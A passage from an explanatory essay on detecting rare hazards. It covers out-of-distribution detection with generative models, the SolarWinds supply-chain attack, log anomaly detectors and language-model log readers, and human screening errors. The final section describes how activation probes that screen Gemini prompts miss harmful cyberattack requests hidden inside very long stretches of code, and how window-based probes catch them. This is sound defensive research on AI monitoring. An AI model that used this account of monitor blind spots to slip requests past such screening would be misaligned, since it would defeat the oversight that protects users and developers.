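| Training pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | faces | 56.0% | 100.0% |
| faces | house numbers | 6.3% | 100.0% |
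| house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

An AUROC of 6 per cent is far worse than guessing, because the flow rates the unfamiliar picture as more normal than the familiar one in nearly every pair. There are more than half as many features as pixel values, so the gain probably comes from what the features represent and not just from having fewer of them.

The changes do not always help. In *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) tested RealNVP on photographs of kinds of object not in ImageNet. The unmodified flow had an AUROC of about 78 per cent. Training it against some of the unfamiliar pictures lowered this to 74 per cent, and adding the new hiding pattern lowered it to 70. Training on features collapsed after about 50 passes through the data. They shrank the pictures to 32 pixels a side, which may have removed much of what distinguished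 the objects.

PixelCNN has no coupling layers but fails in the same way, so coupling layers are probably not the whole cause. It does use convolutions, and *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports a milder problem in flows that use fully connected networks instead. This fits the view that a bias towards local detail contributes to the failure.

### Simple pictures and backgrounds

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue that likelihood mostly measures how simple a picture is. They started with random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until each picture was one flat colour. The likelihood rose at every step. Across a dozen collections, pictures with larger compressed files tended to get lower likelihoods from a model trained on CIFAR-10, with a correlation stronger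 than −0.9.

They therefore subtracted the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A picture scores high when a general-purpose compressor describes it well compared with the trained model. With Glow, using this score raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.3 to 95.0 per cent. The score helped less with pictures as complex as the training data. For CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects, the AUROC rose from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent with Glow, but only from 52.6 to 53.5 per cent with a version of PixelCNN.

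Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. In their model of clothing, a picture's likelihood depended heavily on its share of black pixels. They trained a second model on copies of the training pictures with randomly altered pixels, so that it would learn the background but not the objects, and used the ratio

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

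A low ratio marks a picture as unfamiliar. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 9.5 to 93.1 per cent. The researchers chose the amount of alteration using other unfamiliar pictures, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, so they needed some idea of what to look for. On DNA from newly discovered bacteria, where the share of two of the four DNA letters had misled the original model, the AUROC rose only from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent.

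### Typical sets and estimation error

A very high likelihood can be suspicious. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Similarly, a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, yet nearly all random draws lie in a shell about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 standard deviations away from it. This shell is called the *typical set*. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed flagging inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. Their test works on batches of similar inputs, which limits its use for detecting a single hazard.

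A typicality test would catch the smooth picture in the simple flow, where z² averages 0.04 instead of 1. It would miss a picture that is smooth in one half, with z² at 0, and rough in the other, with z² at 2, because the average is again 1. Something similar seems to happen with real pictures of house numbers. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity through the Lens*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) found that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 also places them about 55.4 from the centre. They suggest that unfamiliarity pushes these pictures outwards, simplicity pulls them inwards, and the two effects happen to cancel.

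Researchers disagree about whether the models are at fault. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical set and the region of highest density can differ, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to errors in the models' estimates. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two clusters on either side of zero peaks at zero, where data hardly ever occur. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a similar example. Estimation error is compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' account, since a bias towards local detail would explain why the errors favour smooth pictures.

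### How the corrections compare

Osada and colleagues compared several corrections on flows trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Score | House numbers | Faces | Small ImageNet pictures | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typicality | 47.9 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| complexity adjustment | 94.1 | 52.8 | 36.0 | 54.3 |
| ratio to a background model | 54.2 | 65.7 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| ratio to a general image model | 75.1 | 94.1 | 81.4 | 67.9 |
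| complexity and density of z, kept separate | 93.5 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 94.0 |

The bottom row shows the paper's own method, which learns which combinations of complexity and density are normal instead of adding the two into one score. It did best overall, but the tests measured how well it distinguished whole collections of pictures, not whether it could find a new kind of object in an otherwise familiar scene.

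The older corrections also did worse here than in their original papers. The background ratio scored 54.2 per cent on house numbers, where Ren and colleagues had reported 93.1, and the complexity adjustment scored 52.8 per cent on faces, where Serrà and colleagues had reported 86.3. Differences between the generative models may explain some of the gap. Brightness also affects detection. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), one form of likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 99.5 per cent on house numbers darkened to a fifth of their normal brightness, but 31.2 per cent on the same pictures at 1.8 times normal brightness.

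Each correction contains an assumption about what hazards look like. The best possible score ranks inputs by

p_hazard(x) / p_normal(x)

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that ranking by low likelihood alone is optimal if hazards are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Pictures spread evenly over all pixel values are random noise, and the uncorrected models in Serrà and colleagues' tests separated noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly. Actual hazards are more like ordinary photographs, so the compressor and the background model are more realistic guesses at p_hazard. Zhang and colleagues prove that without some assumption about p_hazard, no method can guarantee better results than chance.

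### Diffusion models and pretrained features

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in steps, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that a picture's complexity strongly affects the likelihood they assign to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that computing the likelihood exactly does not remove the problem.

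Järve and colleagues instead fitted a diffusion model to features from ResNet-18, a classifier trained on the familiar pictures and their labels. The model's likelihood distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers with an AUROC of 93.3 per cent, about the same as the 92.7 per cent from simply measuring the distance to nearby training examples in the same features.

The result did not hold on ImageNet-200, a larger collection with 200 categories. On unfamiliar pictures that resembled the training data, the diffusion likelihood scored 52.2 per cent, a single bell curve 70.9 and nearest neighbours 81.6. The diffusion model took about 19 hours to train, and the bell curve less than a minute. The researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained. Good features therefore do not guarantee a good likelihood, and a simpler measure of distance may work better.

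Newer detectors use other information from diffusion models. *EigenScore* (2025) scores the covariance of the model's predictions, and *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (2026) uses the model's internal states. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that larger pretrained networks make it possible to detect unfamiliar inputs without labels or further training.

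The choice of features still affects detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises detectors that rely on classifiers trained only on familiar categories. Training a network to tell cats from dogs, for example, does little to make it keep a feature that distinguishes both from a fox.

### A hazard against a smooth background

The simple flow also shows how smooth surroundings can make a small hazard in a quiet region harder to detect. Suppose a hazard with sharp edges covers 1 per cent of a picture, and neighbouring pixels there differ by 0.5, so z is 5 and z² is 25. If the rest of the picture is smooth, with z² at 0.04, the average over the picture is 0.29. The flow rates this picture as more normal than its training data, for which the average is 1. Against an ordinary background, the same hazard would raise the average to 1.24.

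Scoring the picture by its largest z value would reveal the hazard in both cases, because the largest of the 3,072 z values in a training picture is usually below 4. PatchCore also scores a picture by its largest patch distance, and its pretrained features can respond to more than differences between neighbouring pixels.

Local features help when the hazard is visible in a small patch and the features distinguish it from safe content, but they mislead when hazards and safe inputs have the same local statistics. For example, a person in plain dark clothing on a dark road might produce differences between neighbouring pixels as small as those on the empty road, in which case neither the average nor the largest z would reveal the person.

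## A malicious software update from a trusted supplier, and detectors trained on ordinary logs

In the spring of 2020, thousands of organisations downloaded an update containing malicious code for Orion, software made by the Texas company SolarWinds for monitoring and managing computer networks. The update had a valid SolarWinds digital signature because intruders had added their code before the company signed it. A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are harmless. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

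Customers had good reason to treat updates from known suppliers as a safe region. Nearly all such updates are harmless, and security professionals advise installing them promptly because they repair weaknesses that intruders could exploit. There had been malicious updates before, including one in Ukraine that Microsoft's president mentioned in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021). But most customers had probably never received one, so their own records contained no example.

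### From the first breach to the public warning

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | earliest known breach of SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | the intruders make a test run with Orion |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases updates containing the malicious code |
| late May 2020 | the US Department of Justice notices unusual traffic from an Orion server |
| late November 2020 | FireEye, a security company, discovers an intruder in its own network |
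| 8 December 2020 | FireEye announces the breach |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds that Orion is the source |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes ways to detect the code, and the government orders federal agencies to act |

The January 2019 date comes from SolarWinds' chief executive, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). An earlier GAO timeline, *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), gave September 2019 as the start. GAO also found that agencies had preserved their data unevenly, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

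Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and news reports often gave that figure as the number of organisations hacked. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the file, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the code could not contact its operators. Network records suggested that only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the intruders.

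The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. This count may include organisations that the intruders reached in other ways, since the Senate committee's chairman said some victims did not use SolarWinds' products.

### A second phone

FireEye's discovery began with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). FireEye followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the second phone.

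The check was worthwhile because it took so little time. If only one such registration in 10,000 were an intruder's and each check took five minutes, finding one intruder would take about 830 hours. FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation that followed, and together they would have worked that many hours in little more than a day.

The investigators knew from the alert that there was an intruder, but not how the intruder had got in. They followed every other lead before they took apart the Orion update, which contained 18,000 files. Mandia told the Senate committee that the update was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". Searching the least likely places last is a sensible use of time, but it delays the discovery of a hazard in a trusted place, where the prior probability of a hazard is low.

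The Department of Justice had nearly discovered the attack six months earlier. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023), quoting Wired, reports that the department noticed a server running a trial version of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar outside system. Its investigators suspected that hackers had exploited a weakness in the software, and they asked SolarWinds about a specific file. SolarWinds' engineers found no weakness, and the inquiry lapsed after weeks of correspondence, according to beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because the department had already noticed the right server. The investigators seem to have looked for an accidental flaw, but someone had added the code deliberately.

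Most victims noticed nothing. Mandia said that they learned of the breach only when law enforcement or a business partner told them.

### Detectors that learn ordinary behaviour

Computers keep logs of events such as logins, file transfers and errors. Most are *benign-dominant logs*, in which almost every entry is harmless, so developers have plenty of ordinary activity to learn from but few or no examples of intrusions. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out a general way to detect intrusions from such logs, based on the hypothesis that people who exploit a system's weaknesses use it abnormally.

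In Denning's model, the detector keeps a profile of each user's past activity. One version records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of some count, such as files opened per day, and raises an alarm when a new count x satisfies

|x − μ| > d·σ

If a user opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and d is 4, the alarm sounds above 80 files. Denning noted that, whatever the distribution of the counts, the chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day is at most 1/d², or 6.25 per cent when d is 4. Another version estimates how often each type of event follows each other type, and flags unlikely transitions.

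*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies a neural network to the second idea. It works in three steps:

1. It reduces each log line to its fixed wording, so that "received block 17" and "received block 23" count as the same event.
2. An LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, takes the previous ten events and estimates the probability of each possible next event.
3. If the actual next event is not among the nine most probable, DeepLog flags the sequence.

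Du and colleagues trained the network only on normal data, as was done with the factory systems. They used 4,855 sequences from HDFS, a system that stores files across many computers. In testing, the network missed 619 of 16,838 anomalous sequences and wrongly flagged 833 of 553,366 normal ones, a false positive rate of 0.15 per cent. Most of the anomalies in this data set are faults, such as failed file transfers, rather than intrusions, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well the network would catch intruders.

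A simplified login system shows where this approach fails. Suppose that in the training logs, users always open a session, enter a password, request a file and receive it.

| Events in the log | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| session, password, request, file | an employee fetches a file | passes |
| session, request, file | someone gets a file without a password | flagged |
| session, password, request, file | an intruder uses an employee's account | passes |
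| session, password, security notice, request, file | a new version of the software displays a notice | flagged |

The first and third rows contain the same events, so no detector that reads only these events can tell the two rows apart. The same problem arose with the factory's swapped wires and reversed connector. Mandia told the Senate committee that in the SolarWinds case the only sign of intrusion was somebody logging in as an employee. The phone registration helped because it added a fact that the employee could confirm or deny.

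The last row shows the opposite error, in which a harmless event raises an alarm because it is new. New events are common. *AnomalyGen* (Li, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared public log collections with the source code of the systems that produced them. The HDFS collection contains 48 of the 4,846 message types that the HDFS source code can produce, about 1 per cent. Coverage of the other five systems ranged from 1.6 to 12.8 per cent. Many of the missing messages may be very rare in practice, but a detector like DeepLog would flag any of them the first time it appeared.

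Li and colleagues therefore generate extra training data from the source code. Their program traces the paths the code can take, and a language model removes impossible combinations and fills in details such as addresses. One detector's F1 score on HDFS rose from 0.818 to 0.970, but the average gain for deep learning models was about 2 per cent. The method mainly reduces false alarms. It labels the generated sequences by severity level and keywords, so it would still label an intruder's ordinary-looking login as normal.

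An intruder may also already be present during training. If a customer had trained a detector on its logs from September 2020, the detector might have learned that the malicious code's activity was normal. More logs from the same period would have strengthened the error. Logs can also look harmless because other defences blocked the attacks, which is a version of the selective-labels problem in the pneumonia records.

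### Twenty intrusive records in a million

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) calculated how accurate a detector must be for its alarms to be worth reading. He assumed that a system produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

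P(intrusion | alarm) = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, t the share of intrusive records that the detector flags, and f the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real, perfect detection | Share of alarms that are real, 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
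| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |

Even if a detector catches every intrusive record, its false positive rate must be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Denning's limit of 1/d², where d is the alarm threshold in standard deviations from the mean, would guarantee that rate only if d were about 316. A threshold of 4.4 would be enough if the counts followed a bell curve, but extreme values are often far more common in counts of computer activity than in a bell curve.

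In the HDFS test, about one sequence in 34 was anomalous, and 95 per cent of DeepLog's alarms were real. If its error rates stayed the same at Axelsson's base rate, about one alarm in 80 would be real.

The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats each record separately. A detector can reveal an intrusion by flagging just one of its ten records. If it had an independent 30 per cent chance of flagging each record, it would catch 97 per cent of intrusions. Grouping records also helps. If the million records form 10,000 sessions and each intrusion falls within one session, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions gives one false alarm a day alongside two real ones. That requirement is ten times less strict, but the rate is still far below DeepLog's, which is about 15 in 10,000.

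### Sommer and Paxson's objection

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations used them. *Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, argued that this was partly because intrusion detection differs from the tasks where machine learning succeeds. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then looks for similar messages. An anomaly detector is trained only on ordinary activity and must recognise attacks without having seen examples of them. The paper concluded that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to known attacks than at finding novel ones.

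They also pointed to practical obstacles. Network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is common, and each false alarm takes an analyst's time, whereas recommending the wrong book does a shop very little harm. An alarm that only marks activity as unusual leaves the analyst to work out whether it matters. Public data for testing was scarce, partly because real traffic contains private information.

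Sommer and Paxson still supported using machine learning, but recommended choosing a narrow task with a clearly defined threat and examining why a detector succeeds or fails. Their argument agrees with the later proof by Zhang and colleagues that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about what hazards look like. Training on known attacks supplies such an assumption, but it might not have helped with SolarWinds. If none of the known attacks had arrived in a supplier's update, a detector could have learned that such updates are safe.

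Later reviews found that the problems with testing persisted. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, including ignoring the base rate, and found at least three in every paper. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation of Sequence-based Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) examined the standard log collections and found that most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of events and that simple methods could detect them. A high score on these collections is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned subtle patterns in the order of events.

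Language models provide the most substantial reply to Sommer and Paxson. A model trained on descriptions of attacks has some information about what an intrusion looks like before it processes a particular company's logs, so it doesn't have to treat everything unusual as dangerous. It may also use the meaning of the words in a new message to recognise that the message is harmless.

### Language models as log readers

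Research on this approach has grown quickly. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers published from 2020 to 2025 on using language models to analyse logs. It lists changing log formats, rare events and scarce labels among the remaining difficulties.

In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) compared language models with two widely used tools, Wazuh and OpenSearch, on 75 login scenarios they generated on a test network. Wazuh relies mainly on written rules, while OpenSearch looks for statistical departures from past activity. The best language model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

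| Detector | Anomalies missed | Borderline anomalies caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 80% | 2 of 24 |
| Wazuh | 68.6% | 20% | 1 of 24 |
| OpenSearch | 74.5% | 15% | 0 of 24 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy and miss rates that Henshaw and Karmakar report. Llama's advantage was largest on the 20 borderline cases, where the overall pattern was suspicious but no single event was very suspicious. But two false alarms in 24 harmless scenarios is a rate of about 8 per cent, which would produce about 830 false alarms a day in the example with 10,000 sessions. Twenty-four scenarios are also too few to measure the rates that matter. Even OpenSearch's result of no false alarms is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 12 per cent, by the same calculation as for the Shuttle's 24 safe flights.

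Henshaw and Karmakar also helped the language models by giving them a description of each scenario and a list of seven behavioural cues to consider. A team has to know in advance which kinds of behaviour matter to prepare such a list.

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested models on real system logs. They built 600 five-line incidents from four public collections, and half of the incidents were anomalous. Given no examples, Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, flagged at least 98.7 per cent of the incidents in three of the four collections. Its accuracy on those three was 50 to 51 per cent, no better than guessing, yet its F1 scores were between 0.67 and 0.72.

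A detector that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.67 when half of the incidents are anomalous, but it would have an F1 of about 0.00004 at Axelsson's base rate. Patel and colleagues recommend reporting a model's F1 together with the share of incidents it flags.

They also caught an error in their own work. They first tested their comparison version of DeepLog on normal sequences from its training data, which gave an F1 of 0.913. On held-out normal sequences, F1 fell to 0.698. The precision and recall they report imply that it flagged 37 of the 60 harmless sequences in that test. They had trained it on only 240 sequences, so the result doesn't show how well DeepLog can perform. But testing a detector trained only on normal sequences on its own training data hides the false alarms that new, harmless activity would cause.

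The language models did better when Patel and colleagues added the three most similar past incidents, with their correct labels, to each question. F1 reached 0.92 to 0.94 on logs from one supercomputer and 0.88 to 0.89 on logs from another. HDFS remained difficult, partly because dividing the logs into five-line incidents separated related events. The examples also bias a model that might otherwise judge by meaning toward the labels of similar past incidents. If a supplier had always been safe, those incidents would probably all be labeled "normal".

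Cost limits how much text a language model can process. With examples included, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, cost $2.15 per 1,000 incidents. At that rate, a million log lines a day would cost about $430 to process as 200,000 five-line incidents, but a large online service can produce 200 million lines in an hour. Several recent systems therefore use language models sparingly.

*KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides each log sequence into short patterns, such as the steps of one login. It accepts patterns that match normal operation without further analysis and sends only unfamiliar ones to a language model, which reduced the model's use to between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent of the test data. F1 rose from 82.8 per cent for earlier methods to 92.8 per cent. The method can reduce false alarms about new events, because the language model may recognise them as harmless. It helps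 less with harmful activity made of familiar patterns, which may never reach the language model.

*CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only to write the detection rules. The model compares similar normal and abnormal stretches of log, writes short programs to tell them apart, then tests and revises them. Writing the rules cost less than $4 per data set, and average F1 was 3.6 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. Engineers can read the rules easily, and the paper cites a survey in which 75.5 per cent of the tools in practical use were still based on rules. To limit false alarms, the system labels any log that matches no rule as normal, which is the reverse of DeepLog's choice. A new kind of attack would therefore go undetected unless it happened to match a rule for an old one.

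The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better on the same logs. But in systems like KRONE and CodeAD, a step that takes less compute determines what the language model examines or what happens to unfamiliar events, so a stronger model would not remove that step's weaknesses.

### What people miss when threats are rare

Most alarms eventually reach a person, and people also miss more hazards when hazards are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

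Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. When tools were rare, the volunteers stopped searching a picture in less time than they normally took to find a tool. They had found nothing in nearly every earlier picture, so a quick "no" had almost always been right.

Some of these misses may have been hasty key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with more realistic luggage images in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, and people still frequently missed some types of rare targets.

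Experts also miss more hazards when hazards are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms from women with cancer to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. Radiologists who read the same images in a set where half of the women had cancer missed 12 per cent. In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), volunteers who handled simulated email were also worse at spotting malicious messages when 1 per cent of messages were malicious than when 20 per cent were.

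Much of the effect seems to come from a change of threshold rather than a loss of skill. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that people who missed more rare targets also raised fewer false alarms. Some change of threshold is rational. When the share of pictures with a target falls from 50 to 1 per cent, the prior odds of a target fall from 1:1 to 1:99, so someone who wanted only to be right as often as possible should demand 99 times stronger evidence before answering "yes". But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be the same as when targets appear half the time and both errors are equally bad. Screeners who adjust to the rarity of weapons without allowing for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm will miss too many.

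### Planted threats

Airports counter this with *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test if the screener reports it, or that the screener missed a threat if not. Screeners therefore see threats more often than passengers bring them, and supervisors can measure how many the screeners miss.

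If one bag in 50 contains an artificial threat, prevalence is about 2 per cent, which is still within the range where Wolfe and colleagues found many misses. Planting threats in half of the bags would work better but would slow the queue. A possible compromise is to give screeners short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, which in the 2007 experiments reduced misses when people returned to searching for rare targets.

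Security teams can also imitate an intrusion in their own network and check whether anyone notices. FireEye used tools of this kind to test its customers' defences. Planted threats give a direct estimate of the false negative rate, which ordinary logs cannot provide in a region where no real hazard is on record. If analysts find only 12 of 20 imitation threats that arrive through trusted suppliers, they are missing about 40 per cent of threats of that kind, even if no supplier has ever sent a real one.

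The estimate applies only to threats like the planted ones. The testers' beliefs about what is safe can also determine where they plant threats. Before 2020, a team that based its tests on past incidents would rarely have chosen a signed update. If the team chose at random from a list of everything the network accepts from outside, signed updates would be among the candidates even if nobody suspected them.

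## Harmful requests buried in long stretches of ordinary code

A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a language model's prompt and ask a question about it. Such a prompt may contain a million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), nearly all of them harmless. If one sentence is a request for help with a cyberattack, a system that screens prompts has to find it. If the system was trained on short prompts, its training data may include both harmful requests and ordinary code, but not a harmful request surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

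In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested detectors on harmful requests buried in long stretches of ordinary code. A detector that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks, while one that scored the prompt by its most suspicious ten-token stretch missed 3 per cent.

### How an activation probe works

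Using a second language model to screen prompts can double the cost if it is as capable as the first. A smaller one is still expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the extra cost at about 25 per cent when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, screens for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An *activation probe* is far cheaper because it reuses work that the first model has already done. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's *activations*. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the score for token j is

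s_j = w·x_j

where x_j is the list of activations and w the list of weights. The probe then combines the token scores into one score for the prompt. A token's activations also depend on the text before it, so even a probe that scores each token separately has some information about the context.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell from harmless ones because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The training set contained about 3,200 examples, almost all of them short prompts.

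For the long tests, the researchers had Gemini reproduce public code related to a request, then used that code to fill a prompt almost to the model's limit. The harmless prompts contained an ordinary coding query and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last block of code.

Training included no long prompts of either kind, so this test is more like the empty quadrant in the letter experiments than the quadrant filled with other letters. But the harmless training prompts came from ordinary use of Gemini and probably included code, so the probes could learn to score code as safe.

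### Four ways to combine the token scores

The simplest probe averages the scores of all n tokens:

f = (1/n) × Σ s_j

An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token. It computes two numbers for token j, a score v_j and an importance a_j, and takes the weighted average

f = Σ e^(a_j)·v_j / Σ e^(a_j)

A third kind of probe keeps only the highest token score:

f = max v_j

The fourth takes the attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest of these averages:

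f = max over t of [Σ e^(a_j)·v_j / Σ e^(a_j)], with j running from t − 9 to t

A convolutional network with max pooling works the same way. In the study, the last three kinds of probe first passed the activations through a small neural network. They then computed several such results, each with its own set of learned weights, called a head, and added them up.

Suppose that ten tokens in a million-token prompt score +10 because they contain a harmful request, and the rest score −1. The average is

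(10 × 10 − 999,990) / 1,000,000 ≈ −0.9999

An entirely harmless prompt would score −1, so the request has almost no effect on the average. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the same request would have made the average clearly positive.

| Way of combining scores | 50-token prompt | Million-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| average | +1.2 | −0.9999 |
| attention, with 20 times the weight on harmful tokens | +8.2 | −0.998 |
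| maximum | +10 | +10 |
| best ten-token window | +10 | +10 |

Attention can overcome the dilution, but it would have to give each harmful token about 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary one to make the long prompt's score positive. Training on short prompts does little to push the ratio that high, because a ratio of 20 already gives those prompts a score close to the maximum.

The window and the maximum give the same result in this example, but they differ when a single odd token scores +10 by mistake. The maximum is then +10, while the best window, with equal weights, scores only (10 − 9)/10 = +0.1.

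### What the probes missed

The table gives results for six probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers instructed it to read each prompt and judge it.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of linear scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| moving average, then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
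| maximum, with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| best ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| attention, trained on long prompts as well | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The published percentages fit a test with 231 long attacks, of which the averaging probe would have caught 2 and the window probe 224. On short attacks the two probes were only about five percentage points apart, so a developer who tested them only on short prompts would have had little warning that the averaging probe would fail on long ones.

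The attention probe's token scores did contain the information needed to find the attacks. When the researchers kept its learned weights but took the maximum instead of the weighted average, it missed none of the long attacks. It then flagged 43.97 per cent of the harmless ones. (The paper says at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts, but its own results show the opposite problem.)

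Cunningham and colleagues had already noticed that averaging probes do worse on long inputs, because the dangerous part can be a tiny share of the text. They proposed the moving-average probe in the table's third row. It updates a running score

m_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·m_(t−1)

at each token and keeps the highest value that m reaches. The most recent few tokens make up nearly all of the running score, so it behaves much like a short window. On the Gemini prompts it found the long attacks but raised about eleven times as many false alarms on long harmless prompts as the window probe.

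Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The window probe did almost as well without any long training examples. This is good evidence that a bias toward local features can replace training data from a missing region. However, the researchers designed the probe with long prompts in mind and chose it partly for its test results, which they could not have done for a gap that nobody had noticed.

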